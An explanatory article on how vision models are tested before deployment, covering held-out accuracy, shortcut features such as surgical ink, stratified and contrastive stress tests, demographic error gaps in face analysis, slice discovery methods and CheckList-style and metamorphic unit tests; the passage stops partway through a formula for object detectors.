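# Stress tests and unit-style tests of vision models before deployment

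## What accuracy measures, and what it can hide

Vision models are computer programs that take in images and describe what they show. Clinics use them to sort skin photographs and X-rays, and carmakers use them to find pedestrians in a camera feed. Developers collect images with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly agree with those answers, so nobody writes the recognition rules by hand. The resulting rule fits the training images, and developers test the model before deployment to find out where else the rule holds.

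An image classifier takes a whole image and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "melanoma" and "not melanoma". Its answer is the category with the highest score, or any category that scores above a chosen cut-off. An object detector puts a box around each object it finds and gives each box a category and a confidence score. A vision-language model takes images and text, usually a question, and answers in text, so its answers are not limited to a fixed list.

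Scoring a classifier is easy because each image has one label, and the answer either matches it or doesn't. For a detector, the tester has to decide how much a predicted box must overlap the hand-drawn box to count as correct, and has to count missed objects separately from false detections. For a vision-language model, someone must decide whether "a lorry by the kerb" matches "parked truck".

### The held-out test set

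A model can memorise its training images, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Developers therefore keep some labelled images out of training and test on those. They usually create this held-out test set by randomly splitting one collection. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026), a paper on skin-lesion classifiers, split HAM10000, a public archive of 10,015 magnified skin images, into 70% for training, 15% for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 15% for testing. Some lesions appear in the archive more than once, so *CAMEO* kept all images of each lesion in the same set. Otherwise a model could score well by recognising lesions from training. Grouping by lesion still leaves a smaller leak, because two moles on the same patient can end up in different sets.

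Aggregate accuracy is the share of all test images that the model gets right, with every image counted equally. It can mislead even when nothing about the images changes. Attia and Mukherjee's training set held 774 melanomas and 6,224 other lesions. A program that answered "not melanoma" for every image in it would be right 89% of the time and miss every melanoma. On their frozen test set of 342 images, half of which show melanoma, the same program would get 50%.

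Trusting a held-out score means assuming that the same process produced the training and test images, and that the same process selected them (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*). Random shuffling ensures this. Statisticians call such data "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the test result as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Because the contract covers only average performance on images of the same kind, a model can meet it and still fail badly on some group of images, or on any image from somewhere else.

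### Day and night

Suppose a company wants a classifier that detects whether a person is in view of a security camera. The company has two candidate models and a test set of 10,000 images, 9,500 taken in daylight and 500 at night.

| | Daylight (9,500 images) | Night (500 images) | Whole test set | Half day, half night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 60% | 96.1% | 79% |
| Model B | 96.2% | 90% | 95.9% | 93.1% |

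Model A gets 9,610 images right and model B gets 9,589, so anyone who chooses by aggregate accuracy picks A. But A is wrong on 200 of the 500 night images, while B is wrong on 50. Night images make up only a twentieth of the set, so this 30-point gap lowers A's overall accuracy relative to B's by 1.5 points, while A's small lead in daylight raises it by 1.7.

Now the company installs its cameras at a warehouse where half the images are taken at night. A drops to 79% and B scores 93.1%, though neither model has changed. B is more accurate than A once night images exceed about 5.7% of the total. Night images made up 5% of the test set, a share that reflects only when someone took the photographs.

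The warehouse is a mild case of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes later. Only the mix of day and night images has changed, so a developer who knows the model's accuracy on each can calculate its new overall accuracy, provided the warehouse's night images resemble those in the test set. The developer can't do this for fog or a different camera lens if the test set contains no examples of either.

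Robustness is how well a model keeps performing when its inputs change in a stated way. B is more robust than A to a change from day to night, but it may not be more robust to rain. Calling a model "robust" therefore means little without naming the change.

### Shortcuts, and the case of the surgical ink

Model A is weak at night. A model can also look strong by relying on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

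Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy example, a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller. Rules based on shape, position or pixel count all give the right answers on i.i.d. test images, so no number of such images can distinguish them.

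Models can also learn shortcuts from real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

The best-measured example in medicine concerns the violet ink that doctors often use to mark the skin around a suspicious lesion. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether these marks affect a melanoma classifier that already had European approval as a medical device and had been trained on more than 120,000 images. They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign and 23 melanomas) first without ink and then with it, and made a third set by cropping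 the ink out of the marked pictures.

The classifier correctly cleared 84.1% of the 107 benign lesions in the clean images but 45.8% when there was ink on the skin, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Cropping the images reduced them to 3. The classifier caught 95.7% of the 23 melanomas without ink and 100% with ink, but that is a difference of one lesion and supports no conclusion.

The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores rank melanomas above benign lesions regardless of the cut-off, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink seems to have raised scores generally, which left much of the ranking intact but pushed dozens of benign moles above the cut-off for "melanoma". A team that tracked only the ranking measure would have seen a small drop.

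Comparing the same lesions with and without ink gives strong evidence that ink changes the model's output, and heat maps of the influential pixels also highlighted the markings. Why the model behaves this way is less certain. Winkler and colleagues suggest that many of the melanomas in the training images had ink around them, but they altered only the test images, not the training data, so this remains a likely guess. Ink also cannot be the only factor, because the model did better on cropped pictures than on pictures that never had ink. Cropping removes everything else around the lesion and makes the lesion fill more of the frame.

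An ordinary held-out test would not have caught the problem, and might have made it worse. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the ink records a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the image. A model would therefore need to use the ink to get the best possible score on held-out images from the same archive. In the clinic, the ink should not be there yet, because the model is supposed to help the doctor reach that judgement. If nearly every inked lesion in an archive is a melanoma, a random test set will also contain hardly any inked benign lesions, which are the images that would show that the model relies on ink.

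Image artifacts are easy to find in public data. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) examined the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019, a widely used skin-lesion collection, and found ink in 621, rulers in 3,445 and darkened corners in 9,187. Attia and Mukherjee explain how rulers and dark corners can reveal the diagnosis. Clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers are associated with malignancy. The shape of the dark corners varies between devices, and so between clinics, which means it can indicate where the picture came from. They also cite an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which a classifier trained on images with the lesion erased still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists.

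The counts show how many images contain an artefact that a model could use as a shortcut, provided the artefact tracks the diagnosis. They don't show which models did so. But they do show why average accuracy is poor at revealing these failures. A model that got every inked image in ISIC 2019 wrong would lose only about 2.5 points of aggregate accuracy.

### Unit tests and stress tests, before and after machine learning

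Software engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1950s and responded by testing small parts of a program separately. *Production of Large Computer Programs*, a talk Benington gave in June 1956, describes how MIT's Lincoln Laboratory did this while writing the program for an American air-defence system. A typical program of 100,000 instructions had 80 subprograms. The team specified each subprogram in enough detail to predict its exact output for any input, then checked it by running it alone in a simulated environment. By 1964, programmers on the Mercury spaceflight project were running what they called "unit tests".

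Modern unit testing draws heavily on Beck's *Simple Smalltalk Testing* (1994). A test in Beck's framework starts from a known state, does one thing and checks one predictable result. His example adds 5 to an empty set and checks that the set contains 5. Each test builds its own starting state and throws it away afterwards, so that one failure cannot affect the next test.

Stress testing comes from engineering, where it means loading a part or structure beyond normal use, often until it breaks, to find its limit. Software engineers borrowed the term for running a system with too many users or too little memory. Bank regulators use it for simulated recessions.

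Both ideas need some adjustment for a model learned from data, mainly because there is no specification. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, which images show a melanoma, which is why a model is trained to recognize it. Testers call whatever supplies the correct answer an "oracle". According to Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, the data is the oracle in machine learning, and it may misrepresent the problem. A bug-free training program can therefore still produce a model that behaves wrongly, a description that fits the ink case well.

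*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) puts more weight on randomness, and on systems whose answers drift as they keep learning. This is a real difficulty for some systems, but a smaller one for a classifier whose training has ended, which will normally give the same answer to the same image every time. It is harder to decide what the answer ought to be on images that no one has labelled. Without labels, testers can still state how two answers should relate, a rule called a metamorphic relation. For example, a model that detects a pedestrian in a street photograph should still detect the pedestrian when the photograph is mirrored.

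Repairing a learned model also differs from repairing ordinary code. When Beck's set test fails, a programmer looks for the faulty line. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) notes that the fault in a learned model may lie in the data, the learning program or the underlying framework, and that behaviour can change whenever the training data does. Fixing one failure often means retraining, which can make previously correct answers wrong.

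Like a unit test in software, a unit-style test of a vision model checks one expected behaviour against a stated rule for passing or failing. The rule may have to tolerate some errors, because even a good model gets some images wrong. A stress test evaluates the model on inputs chosen to probe a condition that the ordinary test set covers poorly or not at all. These inputs need not be extreme. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a cow on a beach, an ordinary photograph that classifiers fail to recognise when they have come to rely on grass.

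### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues sort stress tests into stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations. They wanted these tests because models from the same training procedure, with nearly equal held-out accuracy, performed differently under stress.

A stratified evaluation divides the existing test set by a feature, such as skin type or time of day, and compares the model's performance across the groups. These groups are also called slices, and either people choose the feature beforehand or a program searches for it. The separate day and night columns in the table above are an example. A stratified evaluation needs no new images if the test set already records the feature, but it can only measure performance under conditions that the test set contains.

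A shifted evaluation measures average performance on a test distribution that differs from the training distribution in a specific way. The test images may be ones to which a program has added noise or blur, or new ones collected under other conditions or with another instrument. The half-night warehouse is a simple example.

Contrastive evaluations work on single examples. The tester takes a base image, makes one or more altered versions and checks whether the output changes in a way it should not. These evaluations include unit-style tests built on metamorphic relations and tests that use generated pairs of images that differ in one respect.

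The last kind of test, which compares a model's answers on matched versions of each picture, can reveal changes that an average hides. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 photographs right, both before and after they are slightly blurred. A shifted evaluation would find no effect. But the ten errors may fall on entirely different photographs each time, which would mean the blur changed the model's answer on at least 20 of them. Winkler and colleagues' pictures form matched sets, with every lesion shown clean, inked and cropped. Their totals imply that adding ink changed the model's answer from "harmless" to "melanoma" for at least 41 benign lesions.

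A contrastive test requires a judgement about which changes to an image should leave the answer the same. Ink beside a mole clearly should not change the answer, but heavy blur over the mole's border is harder to judge because it might change a dermatologist's diagnosis too.

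## Splitting the test set to find weak groups

A stratified evaluation usually takes the least work of these stress tests because it can reuse the existing test set. The tester splits the test set by a chosen attribute, scores the model on each slice, and reports the overall score, the worst slice's score, and the gap between the best and worst slices.

The score has to suit the task, so for a melanoma classifier, the share of melanomas missed in each slice is more useful to a clinic than accuracy. Testers can measure the gap between slices as a difference or a ratio, and one can change while the other stays the same. If a new model cuts the error rate from 9% to 3% on images from one camera and from 3% to 1% on images from another, the difference shrinks from six percentage points to two, but the error rate for the first camera is still three times as high. Testers also need to run the split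 on the exact model they plan to release, since D'Amour and colleagues found that identically trained models can differ in their results by skin type.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first checked two existing collections of test photographs, IJB-A and Adience, and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. So they built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017 they measured these error rates, in per cent:

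| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Splitting by one attribute at a time reveals only part of the problem. Face++ got 16.5% of darker faces wrong, but nearly all of those errors were on women. Its error rate on darker-skinned men was 0.7%, its lowest for any of the four groups.

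As with the day and night images, the overall error rate depends on the mix of groups in the test set. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the parliamentarians but 4.4% of the people in IJB-A. If the test set had matched IJB-A's mix and IBM's error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%.

Photo quality could have explained some of the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the split on the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and made no other errors. Differences between the countries' photographs are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. Skin colour itself may not be the cause either, since the programs may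 have seen few training examples of certain face shapes or of certain ways of presenting as a woman.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% on the same group. The contrast suggests that publicity contributed more to the improvement than general progress did. But the portraits were publicly available by then, so the companies could also have tuned their products to this test.

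### Face recognition since then

Most current evidence is about face recognition, a different task in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Accuracy has risen quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the best system in March 2026 missed about one true match in 500 when comparing police mugshots, at a cut-off that let through one false match in a million.

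Gaps between groups remain in face recognition, mainly in false matches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests hundreds of face recognition systems and splits the results by age, sex and region of birth. The top system of March 2025 wrongly matched pairs of West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, compared with about once in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Such a gap can arise even with excellent photographs, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, because each system uses the same cut-off for everybody. If its similarity scores run higher for one group, more pairs of strangers in that group will score above the cut-off and be wrongly matched.

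That ratio compares the best and worst of 50 groups, so chance inflates it, and a few mislabelled visa photographs can count as false matches. Averaging over the ten top systems and all ages gives a steadier figure, and the false-match rate for West Africans was still about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation of American Scientists' researchers that the rates for racial groups differ by a factor of about 1.5 in practice. NIST's figures are stronger evidence because they rest on over a billion image pairs, though they come from passport-style photographs. Some companies have narrowed the gap in successive versions, while others have widened it. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gap persisted in NIST's results that September.

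British police use face recognition to search a national database, and in December 2025 the government published a *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of that system. At one of the lower settings, searches produced false positives for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* pointed out that the software was several versions old. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, which could mean either that there was no gap between groups or that the test was too small to detect one. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the new algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, according to Bot Mutiny's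 *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

### Hidden groups in medical images

A tester can think of attributes such as sex and skin type in advance. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied groups that nobody had labelled. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan, and a model may do badly on one of them, a problem the researchers call hidden stratification.

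Their clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the cases that a published X-ray model had missed and noticed that many had no drain. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, and found drains in 80% of them. The area under the ROC curve was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Like the surgical ink on moles, the drain is a sign of what a doctor has already decided. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal and who have the most to gain from a correct diagnosis.

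The radiologist found this group by reading the model's mistakes, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call error auditing. This method depends on the auditor noticing a pattern, and a rare group may produce too few mistakes to form one. They also wrote a fuller list of subtypes beforehand and labelled the test set accordingly. They tried this on hip fractures, where an earlier model had an area under the curve of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of all fractures, but 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the subtle ones. The subtle group had only 38 cases, so the 90.0% figure reflects about four missed fractures.

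A low score on a slice can also come from bad labels. In a collection of limb X-rays labeled simply "normal" or "abnormal", a model's area under the curve was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. A radiologist rechecked the images and found that only 60% of the joint disease cases had originally been labeled abnormal. Some of the model's apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct, and a team that tried to fix the model before checking the labels could have made it worse.

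Hospitals record some attributes of each image, such as the patient's age and sex, so developers tend to split the test set by those. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, notes that the groups on which models fail do not always match the recorded attributes. Labelling every other attribute by hand would take too long, so researchers have tried to automate the search for weak groups.

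### How slice discovery works

Slice discovery starts by turning each test image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that images it treats as similar get similar lists. Each embedding can be treated as a point in space, with pictures of white cats on grass in one area and pictures of brown cats indoors in another. The program then uses a record of which images the model got wrong to look for areas where errors are common. A person or another model looks at the images in each of these areas and describes what they share.

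Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the pneumothorax images. They used k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters, and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing them would have had a good chance of spotting the difference. On the limb X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known subtypes.

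K-means forms its clusters without using the model's errors, but later methods take them into account. Domino (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022) uses embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures that places images and sentences in the same space. It fits overlapping, bell-shaped clusters to the embeddings and favours clusters whose images share both a true label and a wrong answer. It can then look up phrases close to each cluster to describe it. Spotlight (d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) searches for dense regions where the model's loss is high. Loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is large when a model is confidently wrong. Unlike Domino, Spotlight returns images without a description.

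In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) fit a linear classifier to each class's errors. For the class "cat", they take images the model did not train on, note which ones it classified correctly, and find the flat boundary in CLIP space that best separates those from the errors. The direction perpendicular to this boundary runs from easy cat images to hard ones. To describe that direction in words, they take a general caption, "a photo of a cat", and a more specific one, "a photo of a white cat on grass", and check whether the step from the first to the second points towards the errors.

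A flat boundary can represent only simple patterns, which makes the results easier to interpret but limits the method to one main failure per class. Domino and Spotlight can return several. In one test, Jain and colleagues trained a model to classify faces as old or young on photographs in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the evaluation images but 89% of the images the method flagged as likely errors.

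They also ran it on chest X-rays, where nobody had planted a weakness. Among images without fluid around the lungs, the flagged ones were often blurry and dim, and 60% of them had been taken from front to back, compared with 38% of the whole class. Hospitals use this position for patients too ill to stand. Their counts imply that the model raised a false alarm on about 18% of front-to-back images and 9% of the others. Here the hospital had recorded the position, so the researchers could check the guess.

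All these methods can find only groups that the embedding keeps apart. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches a network to ignore incidental properties of an image, such as how a scanner processed it, so images that share a harmful property may not sit together in the tested model's own embeddings. Jain and colleagues give another reason to prefer CLIP. The tested model may have memorised the few old women in its training set, and it can then place new pictures of old women far from the memorised ones.

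### Scoring the methods with Precision@10

To compare methods, researchers need data in which the weak groups are already known. A common choice is Waterbirds, a collection in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so models tend to fail on the exceptions. A slice discovery method gets the images and the model's errors but not the list of exceptions, and ranks the images in each slice by how strongly they belong to it. Suppose it returns three slices, and the top ten images in each contain the following:

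| | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Slice 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Slice 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

For each known group, the researcher picks the slice whose top ten contains the most images from that group. This is slice 1 for landbirds on water (a share of 0.8) and slice 2 for waterbirds on land (0.6). Precision@10 is the average of these shares over the known groups, here (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7.

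Slice 3 does not affect the score, and another seventeen useless slices would not either. Extra slices can only raise the score, by offering more chances of a match. Images below the tenth do not count either. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second measure, the share of the whole matched slice that belongs to the known group. For an ordinary classifier on Waterbirds, Domino scored 0.53 on the top ten images but 0.05 on the whole slice, so someone who looked beyond the first few images would have seen mostly unrelated ones.

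### Two recent methods

CB-SLICE, from May 2026, works on concept bottleneck models. Such a model first estimates whether an image shows each of a list of named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then chooses its answer from those estimates alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the answer on images the model got wrong, and clusters those images into slices by their estimates for these concepts. The description of a slice comes from the model's own concept estimates, whereas Domino uses CLIP to estimate what the images have in common.

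Konforti and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds and three other collections. In CelebA, the model had to tell men from women in celebrity photographs and was weak on blond men and on women with heavy make-up. In MetaShift it had to tell cats from dogs and was weak on outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In MNIST-Sum it added two handwritten digits. The Precision@10 scores on one type of concept bottleneck model were:

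| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Spotlight | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Domino | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE had an advantage in these tests because its list of concepts already included those that defined the weak groups. The researchers included the bird's background for Waterbirds and the colour red for the digits, where the model was weak on pairs of ones that were not red. A developer looking for an unknown weakness can't be sure that the list includes the relevant concept. A team with an ordinary classifier would also have to train a concept bottleneck model, whose errors might differ from those of the model it plans to release.

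The slices that matched no known group may be the most useful result. In one, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds because it misjudged their size. About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" in the data were waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone could not explain its mistakes.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) extends slice discovery to object detectors. A street photograph may contain nine cars that the detector finds and one bicycle that it misses, so counting the whole picture as an error makes little sense. GH-ESD instead examines each object separately, and it starts with a description instead of a cluster. A language model uses general knowledge and captions of the test images to describe conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model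 then scores how well each object fits the description, and GH-ESD keeps the description if errors become more common as the fit improves.

To test GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three researchers studied the mistakes of four detectors and defined 21 weak groups for detection, such as rubbish containers that look like trucks. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these groups and to 21 others for a different task. GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73. HiBug2, an older method that tags each object and searches for combinations of tags with many errors, reached 0.63, and FACTS, a clustering method that the researchers had to adapt to detection, reached 0.28. Descriptions based only on general knowledge scored 0.62, while those based only on the captions scored 0.21, so GH-ESD may do less well on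 products or scans for which a language model can supply little general knowledge.

Scores from different papers are hard to combine. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect score of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report scores between 0.53 and 0.72. The two teams tested different models, and Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where the exceptions are rare. Comparisons within each paper are more informative, though each team invented the method that won its own comparison.

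### Slices that fit chance errors

A search through enough groups of images will find some with many errors, even if the errors are random. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of images for no systematic reason, and 1,000 test images are divided into 50 groups of 20. On average, about two groups will have five or more errors, a rate of at least 25%, and the chance that at least one group will is about 89%. On new images of the same kind, the error rate in these groups would return to 10%.

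Slice discovery makes this worse because most methods use the model's errors to define the groups. The last step, describing each group in words, can then make a chance cluster look convincing. Twenty unrelated cat pictures will usually have something in common, and a captioning model will always return some phrase as the closest match.

Counting how often the high error rates of many proposed slices recur on new images would measure the problem directly. Published benchmarks mostly measure whether a method recovers known groups, so the evidence is less direct. HiBug2 proposed 3,666 slices on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, and a language model judged that only 36% of them related to any known weak group, even by a loose standard, compared with 74% of GH-ESD's 102 slices. Some of the remaining slices may be real weaknesses that the three researchers missed, but a developer using HiBug2's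 list would have to look through thousands of candidates, many of them worthless.

The benchmark also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, the scattered errors that could produce false slices. Zhang and colleagues removed these errors by replacing the detectors' output with the correct answer wherever an object belonged to none of the defined groups, so both methods would probably propose more false slices on a real test set.

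As a safeguard, GH-ESD requires errors to rise as objects fit the description better. It rejected "very distant cars" for lack of a consistent trend. The trend test improved F1 by 3.7% on average compared with keeping every slice above a certain error rate. F1 combines the share of proposed slices that are real with the share of real slices found. The gain is small, and a slice can pass by chance because the test takes the steepest trend from many short stretches of the data, some with perhaps as few as five objects. The test also uses the same images that helped suggest the descriptions.

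A better safeguard is to check each slice on images that weren't used to find it. Jain and colleagues measured how well each class's boundary predicted errors on images left out when fitting it, and this score rose and fell with the strength of a bias they had planted. They also took the captions found on one set of images, picked the test images closest to each caption, and found that the model was less accurate on those closest to the "hard" captions. These results are good evidence that the patterns recur on average, but because they are averaged over classes, they don't show how many individual slices failed to recur.

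A team can check whether a weak slice is real by dividing its labelled images in two before searching. It looks for slices in one half, writes a description of each, and only then has people pick out matching images from the other half. Suppose the model normally gets 10% of images wrong, but made 8 errors on the 20 images in a slice. If it makes 70 errors on 200 fresh matching images, the weakness is real. If it makes 22, the slice's high error rate was probably due to chance, or the description missed what the images had in common. Using the original grouping rule to select fresh images helps to tell these apart, since a real slice with a poor description will still have a high error rate. A team that checks dozens of slices should also correct for the number of comparisons.

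This takes more work when the group is rare. If one image in 200 matches the description, a team needs about 40,000 new images to find 200 matches. The team can save effort by searching for matching images directly, as people do with a tool called AdaVision, but it must then avoid selecting mainly images on which the model fails.

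## Unit-style tests of expected behaviour

A team often knows beforehand what a model should do and can choose or make images that test it directly, whereas slice discovery starts from errors the model has already made on images the team already has. A unit-style test needs a named behaviour, a set of inputs, an expected output (or an expected relation between outputs), a tolerance and a verdict.

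The surgical-ink experiment needs little change to become a unit-style test. The expected behaviour is that ink beside a harmless mole does not change the diagnosis. The test compares the classifier's answers for each of the 107 benign lesions, photographed with and without ink. If a clinic tolerated changed answers on at most two lesions, the classifier would fail, because its answer changed on at least 41.

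If the output is a score or a bounding box, the tester also has to decide how much it may change before a case fails. It's best to set both tolerances before running the test, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that lets a favoured model pass.

### The three types in CheckList

The usual way of sorting these tests comes from work on language. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and free software for testing programs that process text. The tester draws a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or typing errors, and whose columns are three types of test.

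A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples that test one behaviour. For a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative, one set contains sentences like "The food is not poor." The equivalent for a pedestrian detector might be 100 daylight photographs of one adult standing on an otherwise empty pavement. A detector that misses the adult in several of these has a serious problem, even if it scores well on crowded streets.

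An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the model's output. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets about airlines and expected the predicted sentiment to stay the same. In vision, slightly darkening a street photograph should not stop a model from detecting a pedestrian.

A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the model's output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. For vision models, covering more of a pedestrian should not raise the detector's confidence, and pasting a second dog into a picture of one dog should change a vision-language model's answer to "How many dogs are there?" from one to two.

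CheckList's invariance tests count a failure only if the answer changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. A score that falls from 0.52 to 0.47 therefore passes. This tolerance is reasonable when testing for gross errors, but less suitable for a car that brakes only when the score is above 0.5, because the same small drop would stop it from braking.

Minimum functionality tests can find faults that testing on a slice misses. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that they had trained to judge film reviews. It was right on 91.5% of the slice of validation sentences containing a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Real reviews probably contain other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can do well on them without handling the negation. Similarly, the field in a photograph of a cow can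 help a classifier identify the cow.

The software builds many cases from one template by filling its blanks with every combination of words from prepared lists. A vision team can do the same with objects, backgrounds and lighting, but it has to check that the resulting pictures look right.

Some evidence suggests that the grid helps people find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that recognises duplicate questions. Those who worked without help wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 faults they considered worth fixing, while those given the list of capabilities and the templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2. Each group had only six people. In a separate five-hour session, the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment program found many previously unknown faults in it, although customers had been using it for some time. The models are long out of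 date, but the method doesn't depend on them.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

Minimum functionality tests need labels, but nobody has labelled most new images. Testers call the lack of a known right output the oracle problem, and it predates machine learning. For example, a programmer who writes a function to compute sines to 100 digits can't easily tell whether its answer for 1.234 is correct. But sin(π − x) always equals sin(x), so the programmer can run the function on 1.234 and π − 1.234 and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, something is wrong. The computer scientist T. Y. Chen proposed this approach, called metamorphic testing, in 1998.

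For a classifier f, an image x and a change T that preserves the label, the metamorphic relation is

f(T(x)) = f(x).

A tester can detect an error without knowing what the image shows. Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, describe a publicly available classifier that correctly labelled a photograph "white shark" but labelled the mirrored version "washbasin". Even a tester who had never seen a shark could tell that at least one of these labels was wrong.

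Directional tests use an inequality. For example, if p(x) is the detector's confidence that image x contains a pedestrian and T covers part of the pedestrian, then p(T(x)) should be at most p(x) + 0.1, where 0.1 is the tolerance.

The measured failure rate depends on how the tester counts violations. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, with the pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the other, and asked vision-language models the same question each time. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o changed its answer on 8% of the shifted pictures, but 19% of the original images had at least one shift that changed the answer. With eight shifts per image, changes scattered at random would have affected about half the images, so the instability was concentrated in a minority of them. Both models the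 researchers tested through a paid service, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are several generations old.

### Relations for object detectors

When a photograph moves, the boxes should move with it. For a detector D, the relation becomes

D(T(x)) = T′(D(x)),

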